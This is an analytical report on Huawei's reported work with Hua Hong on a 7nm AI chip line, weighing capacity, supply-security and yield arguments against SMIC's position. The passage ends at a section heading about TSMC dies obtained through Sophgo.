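# Huawei's work with Hua Hong on 7nm AI chips

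## What Reuters reported and who the companies are

On 16 March 2026, Reuters reported that Hua Hong Group, China's second-largest chipmaker, was preparing to make 7-nanometre (7nm) chips at a plant in Shanghai, and that Huawei was working with it on the process. 7nm is a generation of chip manufacturing that is old by Taiwan's standards but close to the best Chinese factories can do, and Huawei's AI chips depend on it. At the time, SMIC was the only Chinese company that could make 7nm chips.

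Everything new in the Reuters report came from unnamed sources. Four said that Hua Hong's contract chipmaking business was preparing the 7nm process. Three said that Huawei had been working with the chipmaker on it. A separate source said that research had begun in 2025 at Fab 6, the group's most advanced chip factory, with support from Chinese equipment makers including Huawei-backed SiCarrier. Two sources said the target was capacity for a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, and more later. (A wafer is the silicon disc on which a factory makes many chips at once.) One source said that Biren, a Chinese designer of graphics processors, was using the line for a tape-out, which means sending in a finished design to get a first physical prototype.

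The best-supported claim is that Hua Hong has a 7nm process in some state of readiness. Huawei's involvement has nearly as many sources, but Reuters did not say what Huawei contributed. It could have been engineers, know-how, money, test designs or some mixture. As for the starting date and the Biren tape-out, Reuters attributed each to only one person.

Reuters also said it could not determine how Hua Hong achieved the process, how efficiently it manufactures, or which major equipment suppliers took part. Those facts would show whether the line is a commercial operation or an experiment. Hua Hong Group, its chipmaking unit, its listed affiliate, Huawei, SiCarrier and Biren did not respond to the agency's questions. ASML, the Dutch company whose machines SMIC uses to print its 7nm chips, said it does not comment on deliveries.

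In February 2026, TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, had already summarised a Nikkei report that Hua Hong had joined the push into advanced production while central and local governments pressed the main chipmakers to expand. Reuters then identified the process, the plant and the partner.

### Development, test production and volume production

Headlines for the March story differed on whether production had begun. Dawn's *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (2026) matched what the sources had told Reuters. *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, on the German technology site heise, went further than the sources had. The difference matters because the stages of setting up a new chip line can be a year or more apart.

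During process development, engineers work out which materials to deposit, how to print and etch each layer, and the temperature and order of the steps. They run wafers of test structures and measure them. A partner such as Huawei can take part in all of this without buying chips from the production line.

Test production begins when an actual product design goes onto wafers. The prototypes show whether the circuit works, whether the process matches the models the designers used, and roughly what share of the chips is usable. Designers often need a second attempt. Volume production means starting wafers at a steady daily rate for chips a customer has agreed to buy.

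Of the March claims, the collaboration with Huawei belongs to process development and Biren's tape-out belongs to test production. The tape-out seems to be the main basis for Reuters' subheading "test production underway". The figure of a few thousand wafers a month was a plan for the start of volume production. Nobody quoted in March said a Huawei design was on the production line.

Six weeks later, on 28 April, the Reuters reporter Karen Freifeld wrote that Huawei was planning to move part of its AI chip production from SMIC to Hua Hong. The claim appeared in a story mainly about US letters that ordered toolmakers to halt certain shipments to Hua Hong. Freifeld attributed it to "other sources", without saying how many, and did not specify how much production would move, when, or which chip models. The claim goes well beyond the earlier report, because a plan to move production implies that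 Huawei expects to be a customer, which a joint development project alone would not.

The reporting is unclear about what "move" means. Huawei might give up some of the wafers it now gets from SMIC, which would suggest unease about relying on one supplier. It might also keep them all and send its additional orders to Hua Hong, which would look more like an ordinary shortage.

Huawei also cannot simply move an existing design to Hua Hong. Hua Hong Semiconductor's *华虹半导体有限公司关于发行股份购买资产并募集配套资金暨关联交易申请的审核问询函回复* (2026), a reply to questions from the Shanghai Stock Exchange about an acquisition, explains why. A chip designer chooses a process when it first defines a product. It then works with that process's design kit, a package of rules and component models from the foundry, and a factory set up for a different process generation cannot make the resulting chip. Two foundries' 7nm processes can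 also have different rules. Huawei would therefore normally have to adapt a chip for Hua Hong, order new masks and repeat the prototype stage. heise thought it plausible that Hua Hong is adopting SMIC's 7nm process, which would greatly shorten that work, but offered no evidence for it.

### The line at the end of 2026

As of early December 2026, there is no public report of the line producing chips for sale to Huawei, Biren or anyone else. Freifeld's April story remains the latest first-hand account of the 7nm work. It still described SMIC as the only Chinese company able to make 7nm chips, and it repeated the year-end target, which is now a few weeks away.

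Evidence published since then weakly suggests that Hua Hong's line is not yet a real alternative to SMIC. In July, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) described SMIC's limited capacity as a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than the ability to design them. The 15 companies would have less reason to chase SMIC's capacity if a second supplier were already delivering. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, attributes the main processor dies in Huawei's current and next AI chips to SMIC in its analysis of Huawei's output.

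Li (2026), in *Hua Hong Grace eyes silicon photonics expansion*, reported in November on plans by Hua Hong's listed arm to profit from AI through silicon photonics (chips that carry data as light) and power management chips. A company statement of 4 December, in TMTPost's *华虹宏力：无锡三期项目目前仍在设备搬入和产线调试阶段*, concerned a new line in the city of Wuxi that is due to start production in 2027. Neither is about 7nm, but the listed company works only with older processes, so one would not expect it to announce progress at Fab 6.

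Silence is weak evidence in this industry. Much of what outsiders know about SMIC's newest process comes from analysts who bought a Huawei product and took the chip apart. The first solid proof of a Hua Hong 7nm chip may well come the same way, some months after the factory ships it.

### Huawei, SMIC and Hua Hong

Huawei is a Chinese telecommunications and electronics company that designs its own chips, including the Kirin processors in its phones and the Ascend line of AI chips. The United States sanctioned it in 2019. Since then, Huawei has become the central force in the Chinese state's effort to develop domestic chips, according to MERICS, a Berlin research institute that studies China. Yicai Global reported in October 2026 that Huawei had announced 100 million shipments of products with Kirin chips since 2023. Epoch AI estimates 800,000 Ascend units in 2025 and about 1.5 million in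 2026.

Huawei is changing where it gets the silicon for its Ascend chips. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading AI chip of 2025, that found South Korean memory and processor dies from Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker. Huawei had stockpiled much of this foreign material, and Epoch AI expects the stock to run out in 2026. The current Ascend 950 depends far more on SMIC. Huawei also plans to replace its chips quickly. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reported that the Ascend 960DT should be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of the original schedule. So Huawei's need for advanced Chinese manufacturing is growing as its stock of foreign parts shrinks. Huawei is also reportedly building its own chip factories, so Hua Hong may not be its only way to reduce its dependence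 on SMIC.

SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation) is China's largest foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. heise, using TrendForce's figures, puts its 2025 revenue at about $9.3 billion, or 5.3 per cent of the world market, the third-largest share. SMIC began shipping 7nm chips in 2022, four years after TSMC began mass production at 7nm, according to The Standard's *News of SMICs bid to double 7 nm chip production*. It has since improved the process. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, reported that a teardown of a recent Huawei phone chip showed denser circuits than before but still a large gap in efficiency against foreign competitors. Analysts cited by Reuters say the share of usable chips has stayed low. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimates that SMIC will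 have capacity for 60,000 wafers a month at 7nm and below in 2026. Hua Hong's few thousand would be a small addition.

Hua Hong is the world's sixth-largest contract chipmaker, with annual revenue of about $4.5 billion by heise's account, and it reached that rank with older manufacturing processes. The group belongs to the Shanghai government. Its listed arm, Hua Hong Semiconductor, changed its name to Hua Hong Grace Semiconductor in 2026. It makes products such as microcontrollers, image sensors, power switches for electric cars and chips for phone chargers. These products often don't benefit from smaller circuits, and the skill lies in handling high voltages or building memory or light sensors into the chip. The listed company said in its filing that it could process 216,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, counted as 12-inch wafers, and that it ran its factories slightly above nominal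 capacity that year.

Another part of the group handles advanced logic, meaning processors whose value comes from small, fast transistors. In a 2023 document printed by China Securities Journal (2023), Hua Hong Group said that the listed company handles specialty processes, while a business it called Shanghai Huali handles advanced logic. Fab 6 in Shanghai makes logic chips with 28nm and 22nm processes, according to the company's website. A 7nm process there would be a jump of more than one generation.

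Reuters calls the group's contract chipmaking business "Huali Microelectronics", but the legal entity of that name has only 65/55nm and 40nm production. The group's listed company acquired that entity, as Chen (2026) reported in September in *Hua Hong Grace completes Huali Micoelectronics acquisition, state parent raises stake*. The group's foundry work below 40nm sits in separate companies that the listed company does not own. For this report, it is enough to treat the 7nm line as Hua Hong Group's.

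### Dies, nodes and yield

Modern factories make advanced chips on wafers 300 millimetres across. They build many copies of the same circuit on each wafer, layer by layer, then cut the wafer into pieces called dies. "Chip" can mean either a die or the finished product, and for AI processors these are different things. An Ascend 950, for example, contains two processor dies of about 400 square millimetres each, together with memory and other parts, in one package.

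A chip process's generation is called its node, and node names such as "7nm" stopped being measurements long ago. James (2026), in *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A*, reports that SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, examined a Huawei Kirin 9030 made on SMIC's newest 7nm-class process, called N+3, and found a metal pitch of 32.5nm. Pitch is the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next, so it covers a wire and the gap beside it, neither of which is 7nm wide. Transistor density is a better guide to how advanced a process is. Epoch AI puts N+3 at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half the density of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest AI chips.

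Yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work. It largely decides what a good chip costs, since the factory spends the same on a wafer whether most of its dies work or few do. The main enemy is the random defect: a particle, a broken wire, two wires that touch. If such defects fall evenly over the wafer at an average density D, and one defect is enough to ruin a die of area A, then the expected yield Y is

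Y = e^(−A × D)

Yield falls exponentially as die area increases, so large dies have much lower yields. At a hypothetical density of 0.2 defects per square centimetre, a die of 400 square millimetres (4 square centimetres) has a yield of e^(−0.8), or about 45 per cent. A die of 665 square millimetres, the size Huawei used in the Ascend 910C, has a yield of about 26 per cent. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei moved to smaller dies for the 950, which relies more on SMIC.

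Designers can reduce the effect by building in spare circuits and switching off the damaged ones, so real AI chips have better yields than the formula predicts. Larger chips still tend to have lower yields, however, which makes an AI processor close to the hardest product with which to start a new 7nm line. But as heise points out, buyers of AI chips may care less about cost than buyers of phone processors, so a line with poor yield might still find customers.

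### Reaching 7nm without extreme-ultraviolet light

Chip factories print circuits with light. A machine coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film called the resist, and a scanner projects the pattern of one layer onto it through a mask. After development, the resist covers only part of the surface, and another machine etches away the bare parts. The factory repeats this for dozens of layers.

The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be. For a regular set of parallel lines, the smallest pitch that one exposure can print is

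smallest pitch = 2 × k × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength, NA (the numerical aperture) expresses how wide a cone of light the lens can gather, and k is a factor for the quality of the printing process that cannot fall below 0.25. The best machines that ASML may sell to China use deep-ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193nm. They hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer, hence the name immersion lithography, and the water allows an aperture of 1.35, where air would keep it below 1. With k at its limit, the smallest pitch comes out at about 71nm. Factories stay somewhat above that in practice.

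Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5nm. For standard EUV machines, which have an aperture of 0.33, the same formula gives a limit of about 20nm, so a single exposure can print a pitch of 32.5nm. Only ASML makes EUV machines, and export restrictions bar it from selling them to China.

A Chinese foundry has to build lines 40nm or less apart with a machine that cannot print them closer together than 71nm. Engineers solved this problem with multiple patterning before EUV machines were ready. TSMC's first 7nm process, which heise describes as the reported model for SMIC's, did not use EUV. Multiple patterning has two main forms.

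One form of multiple patterning splits a layer's pattern between masks. If a layer needs lines at a 40nm pitch, the factory puts every other line on one mask and the remaining lines on another, so each mask has a pitch of 80nm, which is easier to print. The factory prints and etches the lines of the first mask, coats the wafer with fresh resist, and then prints and etches the lines of the second mask in the gaps, offset by 40nm.

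The result depends on how far the later exposure shifts from its intended position. A 40nm pitch leaves gaps of about 20nm between lines. If the later exposure lands 1.5nm to one side, the gaps on that side shrink to 18.5nm and those on the other side grow to 21.5nm, which affects the circuit's speed and the risk that neighbouring lines touch. A 1.5nm shift is realistic. According to heise, that is the limit on the alignment accuracy of the machines ASML may sell to China, while ASML's best machines achieve less than 1nm.

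The other form avoids most of the alignment problem by letting a thin film set the distances:

1. The scanner prints temporary lines at a pitch that it can manage, say 80nm.
2. A deposition machine covers everything, including the sides of the temporary lines, with a film of very even thickness.
3. An etching machine removes the film from the flat surfaces and leaves it standing on the sides.
4. Another etch removes the temporary lines themselves. Two thin walls remain for every line that the scanner printed, so the pitch is now 40nm.
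5. A final etch transfers the pattern of the walls into the layer below.

If the factory repeats the sequence with these walls as the temporary lines, the pitch halves again, to 20nm. This always produces a grid of long parallel lines, but a circuit needs lines that stop and start. The factory therefore adds exposures with cutting masks to remove the unwanted pieces, and alignment matters again in this step.

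SMIC's metal lines, 32.5nm apart, are too close together to make by doubling, which only halves the theoretical limit of 71nm to nearly 36nm. A layer that fine needs the pattern split three ways or the film sequence run twice. An older 7nm process with metal lines about 40nm apart can use doubling in those layers. Nobody outside the companies seems to know which kind of process Hua Hong is attempting, and the difference would affect both how hard the chips are to make and how good they are.

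Multiple patterning raises costs, first by using more machine time. A layer that an EUV scanner prints in one exposure may take an immersion scanner three or more. If ten layers of a chip each need three exposures instead of one, every wafer makes twenty additional trips through the scanner, and a factory with the same number of scanners finishes fewer wafers a month. Each exposure also needs its own coating, developing, etching, cleaning and measuring, on machines that the factory must buy as well. The additional masks add to the cost of every new design. Epoch AI makes the same point about SMIC's attempts to go beyond its present process, saying that more complex multiple patterning lowers throughput and raises both costs and the risk that the process fails.

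Each additional pass also lowers the yield, because the defect density D in the formula above is the sum of what all the steps contribute. Suppose that each pass adds only 0.02 defects per square centimetre, again an invented figure. One pass would lower the yield of a 400-square-millimetre die by about 8 per cent of its previous value, which a factory could tolerate. Ten passes would cut it by more than half, from 45 per cent to 20 in the earlier example, and the factory would also pay for the ten passes on the dies it throws away.

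Foundries can still make 7nm chips with immersion machines, and SMIC has been shipping them for years. But without EUV, a Chinese foundry with a working process has further to go before it can supply chips in useful numbers. Working without EUV also makes the choice of tools important at every step, from the scanner to the machines that deposit and etch the films. Chinese suppliers are trying to provide all of these tools. In March, heise wrote that Chinese lithography machines had only reached the 28nm generation, but DIGITIMES's *Shanghai rises as China's lithography hub* (2026) refers to reports by July that a Chinese-made immersion machine had entered mass production. It is not publicly known whether Fab 6 has one.

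### Four possible reasons

Neither Huawei nor Hua Hong has confirmed the collaboration, and Huawei has given no reason for it. Any explanation is therefore an inference from the companies' circumstances and from what a few anonymous people told Reuters. Four explanations are plausible, and more than one may be true.

- SMIC cannot make as many AI chips as Huawei needs.
- Huawei wants a second source, another manufacturer able to make its chips, in case it loses access to SMIC.
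- Huawei wants a production line on which Chinese toolmakers, SiCarrier among them, can prove that their machines work.
- The Chinese state is building a second advanced foundry for the whole domestic industry, and Huawei is one participant in that project.

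## The case that SMIC cannot make enough chips for Huawei

The simplest explanation for the collaboration is that Huawei needs more 7nm wafers than SMIC can supply. Huawei is using up the processor dies it obtained from TSMC, so SMIC must now make dies that used to come from Taiwan. Huawei also plans to sell more AI chips, with more silicon in each one, while rival Chinese designers compete for the same production lines. A new process takes a year or more to reach volume production, so if Huawei expected a shortage in 2027 or 2028, it would have had to start looking for extra wafers around 2025, when research at Fab 6 reportedly began.

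Several analysts have described a shortage, but none of them gave it as the reason for the Hua Hong deal. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, wrote that Huawei's September conference included "a candid admission that supply cannot keep up". The admission concerned Huawei's AI products in general, and the shortage could be of memory as easily as wafers. Liang and Li called SMIC's 7nm capacity the more immediate constraint, but they were writing about Chinese AI chips as a whole. TMTPost's *华为43%，寒武11%* (2026), by a pseudonymous columnist, also covered Chinese AI chips as a whole, and mentioned Hua Hong only as a company still building up production. The April report of Huawei's plan to move production, published in The Standard as *US orders chip equipment companies to halt some shipments*, gave no reason for the plan.

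Two research groups that have modelled Huawei's output disagree with the shortage explanation, at least for now. SemiAnalysis forecast in 2025 that SMIC would stop being the bottleneck for Ascend chips by the end of that year. Epoch AI thinks high-bandwidth memory currently limits Huawei's production.

### SMIC's record as Huawei's supplier

In 2023, TechInsights, a firm that analyses chips by taking them apart, examined the Kirin 9000s, the processor in Huawei's new Mate 60 Pro phone. It found that the spacing of the transistors and of the lowest layers of wiring was finer than SMIC's 14nm process could make but coarser than in 5nm chips. It concluded that SMIC had made the processor on a 7nm process called N+2. The die was 107 square millimetres, only 2 per cent larger than the Kirin 9000 that TSMC had made for Huawei at 5nm.

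SMIC had made 7nm chips with multiple patterning. In *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card*, Dick James expected that SMIC could use the same method to reach 5nm and potentially 3nm, if China was willing to ignore the cost.

SMIC has since moved to N+3, the denser 7nm-class process that Lee reported in July 2026 based on a teardown of the Kirin 9030. Epoch AI says Huawei's Ascend 950 and 960 both use N+3, and expects the Ascend 970 to use its successor, N+4, which would fit about 20 per cent more transistors in the same area. SMIC has therefore kept improving its process for Huawei for at least three years without EUV.

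SMIC's record with AI chips is shorter, because many of the Ascend 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC. According to Epoch AI, Huawei got around US export controls in 2024 by buying roughly $500 million of TSMC's 7nm wafers through another company, Sophgo. Huawei's Ascend output in 2025 is therefore weak evidence of how many chips SMIC could have made.

The same caution applies to Huawei's large installations. In September 2026, Huawei said it had shipped more than 1,000 supernodes, systems that link many AI chips to work as one, to more than 370 customers. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) identified them as 910C systems, although some Chinese reports said they used the newer 950. If TechNode is right, much of the silicon in them may be Taiwanese. The 950, whose first version was in mass production by early 2026, is the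 first real test of whether SMIC can supply Huawei's AI business largely by itself.

### How many advanced wafers SMIC can make

SMIC does not publish the capacity of its 7nm lines, and outside estimates differ by a factor of three. In 2025, SemiAnalysis forecast that capacity would rise from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of that year to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.

In February 2026, Nikkei's sources put China's entire output of relatively advanced chips much lower, at fewer than 20,000 wafers, presumably per month, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). The TMTPost columnist wrote that SMIC aimed for 70,000 a month by the end of 2026 but gave no source. The Financial Times had earlier reported that SMIC planned to double its 7nm capacity during 2026, according to The Standard, but sources disagree on SMIC's starting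 capacity, so it is unclear how much it would make after doubling.

Some of the gap may exist because the sources counted different things. Capacity is the number of wafers a factory could process with its installed machines, while output is the number it finishes. A line that is still being set up can have far more capacity than output. The sources may also define "advanced" differently. Or SemiAnalysis may have been too optimistic, since its forecast depended on SMIC installing and tuning many machines on schedule.

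TrendForce's *China’s Top Two Foundries Hit Capacity Crunch* (2026) reports that SMIC used 93.7 per cent of its total capacity in the second quarter of 2026, up from 93.1 per cent in the first. This figure, often cited in discussions of SMIC's supposed shortage, covers everything the company makes, most of which uses older processes. Total capacity was 1.1 million wafers a month, counted as 8-inch wafers, which have less than half the area of the 12-inch wafers used for advanced chips. Even 60,000 advanced wafers a month would be only about an eighth of the total. If the 7nm lines ran at 80 per cent of capacity instead of full, the company-wide figure would fall by only 2.5 percentage points.

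SMIC's managers attributed the strong demand largely to the chips used alongside AI processors in servers. Co-chief executive Zhao Haijun said customers had already booked one type of power-management chip through the end of 2027. Those orders are not evidence that Huawei is short of 7nm wafers, but filling them takes money, and perhaps floor space, that SMIC could otherwise use for 7nm production.

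### How many wafers Huawei needs

Huawei's targets have risen, but some are given in dies and others in finished chips. IEEE ComSoc, the blog of a society of communications engineers, described a plan to produce as many as 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026, a figure that included dies in stock and relied on Huawei's own yield estimates. Epoch AI more recently estimated 1.5 million finished chips, close to the number the Wall Street Journal reported Huawei expected to ship. Since the 910C and the 950 each contain two processor dies, 1.5 million chips would require about 3 million dies, nearly twice the earlier target.

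Epoch AI's estimate consists of about 1.07 million 950s and 430,000 of the older 910Cs. By a rough calculation, SMIC would need to process about 6,000 wafers a month to make all the dies at the defect density used as an example earlier, 0.2 per square centimetre. Losses during packaging might raise this to 8,000. SMIC's actual yields could be better or worse, and any remaining TSMC dies would reduce the number. SemiAnalysis' own baseline scenario, with much higher Ascend production, needs at most 20,000 SMIC wafers a month.

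Huawei's phone chips probably take about as much. Yicai Global's figure of 100 million products with Kirin chips since 2023 averages around 2.6 million a month. Epoch AI puts the die size of the recent Kirin 9020 at 137 square millimetres and uses an illustrative yield of 70 per cent. On those numbers, Huawei's phones and other consumer devices need about 8,000 wafers a month. The newest Kirin and the Ascend 950 share the N+3 process, so Huawei's phone and AI businesses compete directly for wafers.

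In total, Huawei would need 14,000 to 16,000 wafers a month in 2026. If SMIC can process 60,000, that is about a quarter of its advanced capacity, and the shortage explanation looks weak. The explanation looks strong if Nikkei's sources were right, because Huawei would then need most of the country's advanced output. Even if total capacity is sufficient, SMIC may be short of N+3 capacity, because a line set up for N+2 cannot make a 950 without changes.

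The case is stronger for the next two years. At Huawei's September 2026 conference, rotating chairman David Wang announced earlier dates for the next generation of Ascend chips (AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, 2026; Cooter, *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster*, 2026). ABC News' *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026) gives the dates for the two generations after that.

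| Chip | Expected date | Change from the 2025 plan | Process, according to Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | In production since early 2026 | None reported | N+3 |
| Ascend 950DT | Fourth quarter of 2026 | None reported | N+3 |
| Ascend 960DT | First quarter of 2027 | Three quarters earlier | N+3 |
| Ascend 960PR | Third quarter of 2027 | One quarter earlier | N+3 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | None reported | Probably N+4 |
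| Ascend 980 | 2029 | New to the plan | Not known |

The PR and DT versions of the 950 use the same processor die with different memory. PR chips are for processing an AI model's prompt, which needs a lot of computation but less memory bandwidth. DT chips have faster memory, which suits generating the model's answer.

Huawei says the 960 will double the performance of the 950. Both use N+3, so the improvement cannot come from smaller transistors. Epoch AI expects most of the gains up to the 970 to come from larger dies, more dies in each package, or both, which would use more wafer area per chip. On the same yield assumptions, 1.5 million 950s a year would need about 4,000 wafers a month. If extra silicon provided all of the improvement, the same number of 960s would need about 8,000. The same number of 970s, with four times the performance of the 950 and only 20 per cent more transistors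 per square millimetre, would need about 13,000. Better circuit designs should reduce these numbers, but larger dies would increase them by lowering the yield.

Huawei also uses large numbers of chips to compensate for the weakness of each one. Cooter reported that Huawei plans to join 960-based systems into clusters of up to 512,000 processors. One such cluster would contain about a third as many chips as Epoch AI thinks Huawei will make in 2026. That figure is a maximum size and not an order, but the strategy only works if Huawei can get very large numbers of chips.

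Bringing the 960DT forward by three quarters means Huawei needs wafers sooner, but it also suggests that Huawei is confident SMIC can supply at least the first batches. Hua Hong's line is too small and too new to help much.

Epoch AI considers memory the present limit but describes how SMIC's wafer output could become the bottleneck. If Huawei responds to scarce memory by pairing each gigabyte with more computing power, each chip will need more processor silicon. A wafer shortage therefore justifies preparing a new line for 2028 more convincingly than it explains Huawei's supply problems in 2026.

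### Who else wants SMIC's wafers

Huawei competes with other Chinese chip companies for those lines. The research firm IDC counted about 4 million AI accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025, according to a Tencent Technology article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Nvidia supplied about 2.2 million and Chinese companies about 1.65 million. Huawei shipped about 812,000, slightly fewer than its domestic rivals combined. The largest of those rivals were Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, with 265,000, and Baidu's Kunlunxin and the independent designer Cambricon, with about 116,000 each.

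Some of those rivals did not rely on SMIC before. The TMTPost columnist, citing The Information, wrote that Kunlunxin had mainly used Samsung's factories and was moving production to SMIC. The column also described T-Head's orders as returning from TSMC. SMIC is therefore gaining new customers at about the same time as Huawei's stock of TSMC dies is running out, so demand for SMIC's wafers can grow faster than sales of Chinese AI chips.

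The column also gives the most detailed account of how SMIC divides its N+2 capacity. It puts Huawei's share at 43 per cent under a five-year contract, Cambricon's at 9 to 11 per cent and T-Head's at 5 to 8 per cent, with start-ups such as Biren and Moore Threads served last. These figures deserve little trust because they are inconsistent. The column equates Huawei's 43 per cent with 15,000 wafers a month, which implies a total of about 35,000, half the 70,000 it gives elsewhere. It also later gives Cambricon's share as 14 per cent. The ranking of customers is more believable than the percentages, since the Financial Times also described Huawei as SMIC's largest customer for 7nm chips.

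One anecdote in the column suggests that Huawei has had trouble meeting orders. An unnamed industry source said that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, bought from the much smaller designer Iluvatar CoreX because Huawei could not deliver and Cambricon had only just resumed supply. Like the admission Peddie described, the anecdote does not show which component was missing.

The shortage argument is weaker for Huawei because SMIC serves it first. When wafers are scarce, SMIC's smaller customers should run out before Huawei does. Biren's reported use of Hua Hong's line for a prototype fits this pattern, but Huawei has less need to look elsewhere. Huawei could still benefit if Hua Hong took some orders from Huawei's rivals and freed up lines at SMIC. However, that would not explain the April report that Huawei planned to move some of its own production.

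### Why not expand SMIC instead?

If Huawei only wants more wafers, SMIC seems the obvious supplier. It has a working 7nm process and people who know how to run it, so a new machine should produce usable chips sooner there than at Hua Hong. Huawei would not have to adapt its designs either. SMIC is also expanding by far more than Hua Hong's initial target. TrendForce reported that SMIC added capacity for 8,000 12-inch wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026 alone, although this covered all its processes, not just 7nm.

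One possible reply is that SMIC has run out of clean-room space, the filtered and vibration-controlled floors on which chipmaking machines stand. Fab 6 already has a clean room, and converting part of it could be quicker than building a new one. The public evidence that SMIC lacks space is weak. Zhao said in August that SMIC might add equipment at existing factories that had room, but he was discussing chips made on older processes, so the 7nm plants may still lack room. Hua Hong may also need new buildings to expand. The US letters of April covered a second site, 8a, which sources believed was under construction.

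A shortage of engineers could also limit SMIC, but there is no public evidence of one. Splitting the work between two companies would normally make such a shortage worse, because Hua Hong would need experienced engineers too. Huawei might be able to provide some of them. SemiAnalysis says that Huawei works with SMIC on process technology. The TMTPost columnist says that engineers from Huawei's chip design arm spent three years beside SMIC's production line, and that the arm's test chips supplied more than 60 per cent of the data used to check improvements in N+2's yield. If that is even roughly true, Huawei knows a good deal about making 7nm chips and could help Hua Hong. But engineers sent to Fab 6 could not also work on SMIC's yield, and a better yield there would give Huawei more chips too.

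The best-supported reply is that SMIC divides its wafers among many customers, so Huawei might pay for an expansion there and still have to share the new capacity with other chipmakers. Zhao said in November that SMIC had adjusted its allocation of capacity because Chinese customers' demand was growing faster than demand overall (Ma 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles*). The AI-related products Zhao named were power, memory and controller chips, so the statement is evidence that SMIC reallocates capacity but not that Huawei loses out at 7nm. At Hua Hong, Huawei could ask for a guaranteed share of the wafers in return for helping to develop the process. Nobody has reported such an agreement, and Biren's presence suggests that the line is not for Huawei alone.

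Hua Hong may also have been able to buy tools that SMIC could not. US rules restrict equipment sales to Chinese factories that make advanced chips, and Fab 6 was officially a 28nm and 22nm plant. The letters of April 2026 ordered US toolmakers to halt certain shipments to it, which suggests that some deliveries had been possible until then. If so, China could have obtained more equipment by using both companies than by expanding SMIC alone. This may have been a good reason to choose Hua Hong in 2025, but it has been a much weaker one since the letters.

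Huawei also appears to be preparing larger sources of extra wafers than Hua Hong. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that three plants dedicated to Huawei's AI chips would start up by the end of 2026, and that their combined output could exceed SMIC's existing output on similar lines. It was unclear who owned them, and Huawei told the newspaper it had no plans for plants of its own. SemiAnalysis nevertheless says that Huawei is building factories. If the three plants reach the reported size, the few thousand wafers planned at Hua Hong would add little to Huawei's supply. The plants would make sense if Huawei expects to need far more wafers than SMIC can offer, but also if it has enough wafers and does not want to get them all from SMIC.

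## The case that Huawei wants protection against losing its only supplier

Huawei lost its main chip supplier in 2020, when US rules ended its access to TSMC, and its chip business nearly disappeared before SMIC was ready to take over. Huawei may be working with Hua Hong so that it never again depends so heavily on one foundry. This explanation holds even if SMIC can supply enough wafers. It also fits the April report that Huawei planned to move some production away from SMIC, although none of Reuters' sources gave this as the reason.

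### How Huawei lost TSMC

The United States cut Huawei off in three steps. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei and 68 affiliates, including its chip design arm HiSilicon, on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) required a licence to sell them goods subject to US export rules, and the department would normally refuse one. TSMC could still make chips for Huawei, because chips made in Taiwan generally fell outside those rules unless they had enough American content.

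A second rule, in May 2020, closed that gap by covering chips made with American equipment. Under the Federal Register's *Export Administration Regulations* (2020), a foundry needed a licence to supply Huawei with a chip Huawei had designed if the foundry relied on equipment, including testing equipment, derived from certain US technology. TSMC could deliver chips already in production until 14 September. Frumusanu (2020) pointed out in *TSMC Confirms Halt to Huawei Shipments In September* that all foundries used American-made equipment, so in theory the rule barred even SMIC from supplying Huawei.

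Huawei could still buy chips that other companies had designed. On 10 August 2020, Fortune (2020) quoted an analyst who thought the Taiwanese designer MediaTek was a good alternative because Washington had less power over it. A week later, the third rule took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) extended the licence requirement to any transaction in which Huawei was the buyer, recipient or end user, regardless of who had designed the chip.

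TSMC coped easily with losing Huawei's business. Huawei had been its second-largest customer, with 14 per cent of its 2019 sales, according to Caixin's *TSMC Cuts Off Computer Chip Sales to Huawei Under U.S. Sanctions* (2020). But TSMC's chairman said the company was working with other customers to fill the capacity, and it forecast higher revenue for the next quarter.

Huawei had no such replacement. HiSilicon's revenue fell from $8.2 billion in 2020 to $1.5 billion in 2021, according to Gartner figures in the South China Morning Post's *China's semiconductor ambitions take a hit after Huawei's HiSilicon drops out*. TechNode (2022), using Counterpoint Research data, reported that HiSilicon's share of the world market for smartphone processors fell from 16 per cent in mid-2020 to zero in 2022, when its stock of chips ran out. In November 2020 Huawei sold its phone brand Honor so that Honor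 could buy foreign-made chips again, according to Asia Times.

Huawei had anticipated this risk. Before the May 2020 rule, it was already shifting some production to SMIC, which it had considered second-tier, according to a Reuters source quoted in Huawei Update's *Huawei chip unit shifts production to SMIC from TSMC*. But it started too late to avoid a gap, and its stock of phone processors ran out about a year before the first phone with SMIC's 7nm Kirin went on sale in August 2023.

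Sales recovered quickly after that. Huawei shipped 11.7 million phones in the first quarter of 2024, 70 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Huawei reportedly keeps getting advanced chips* (Lim, 2024). The recovery depended on a single foundry, as the earlier business had.

### The TSMC dies that came through Sophgo

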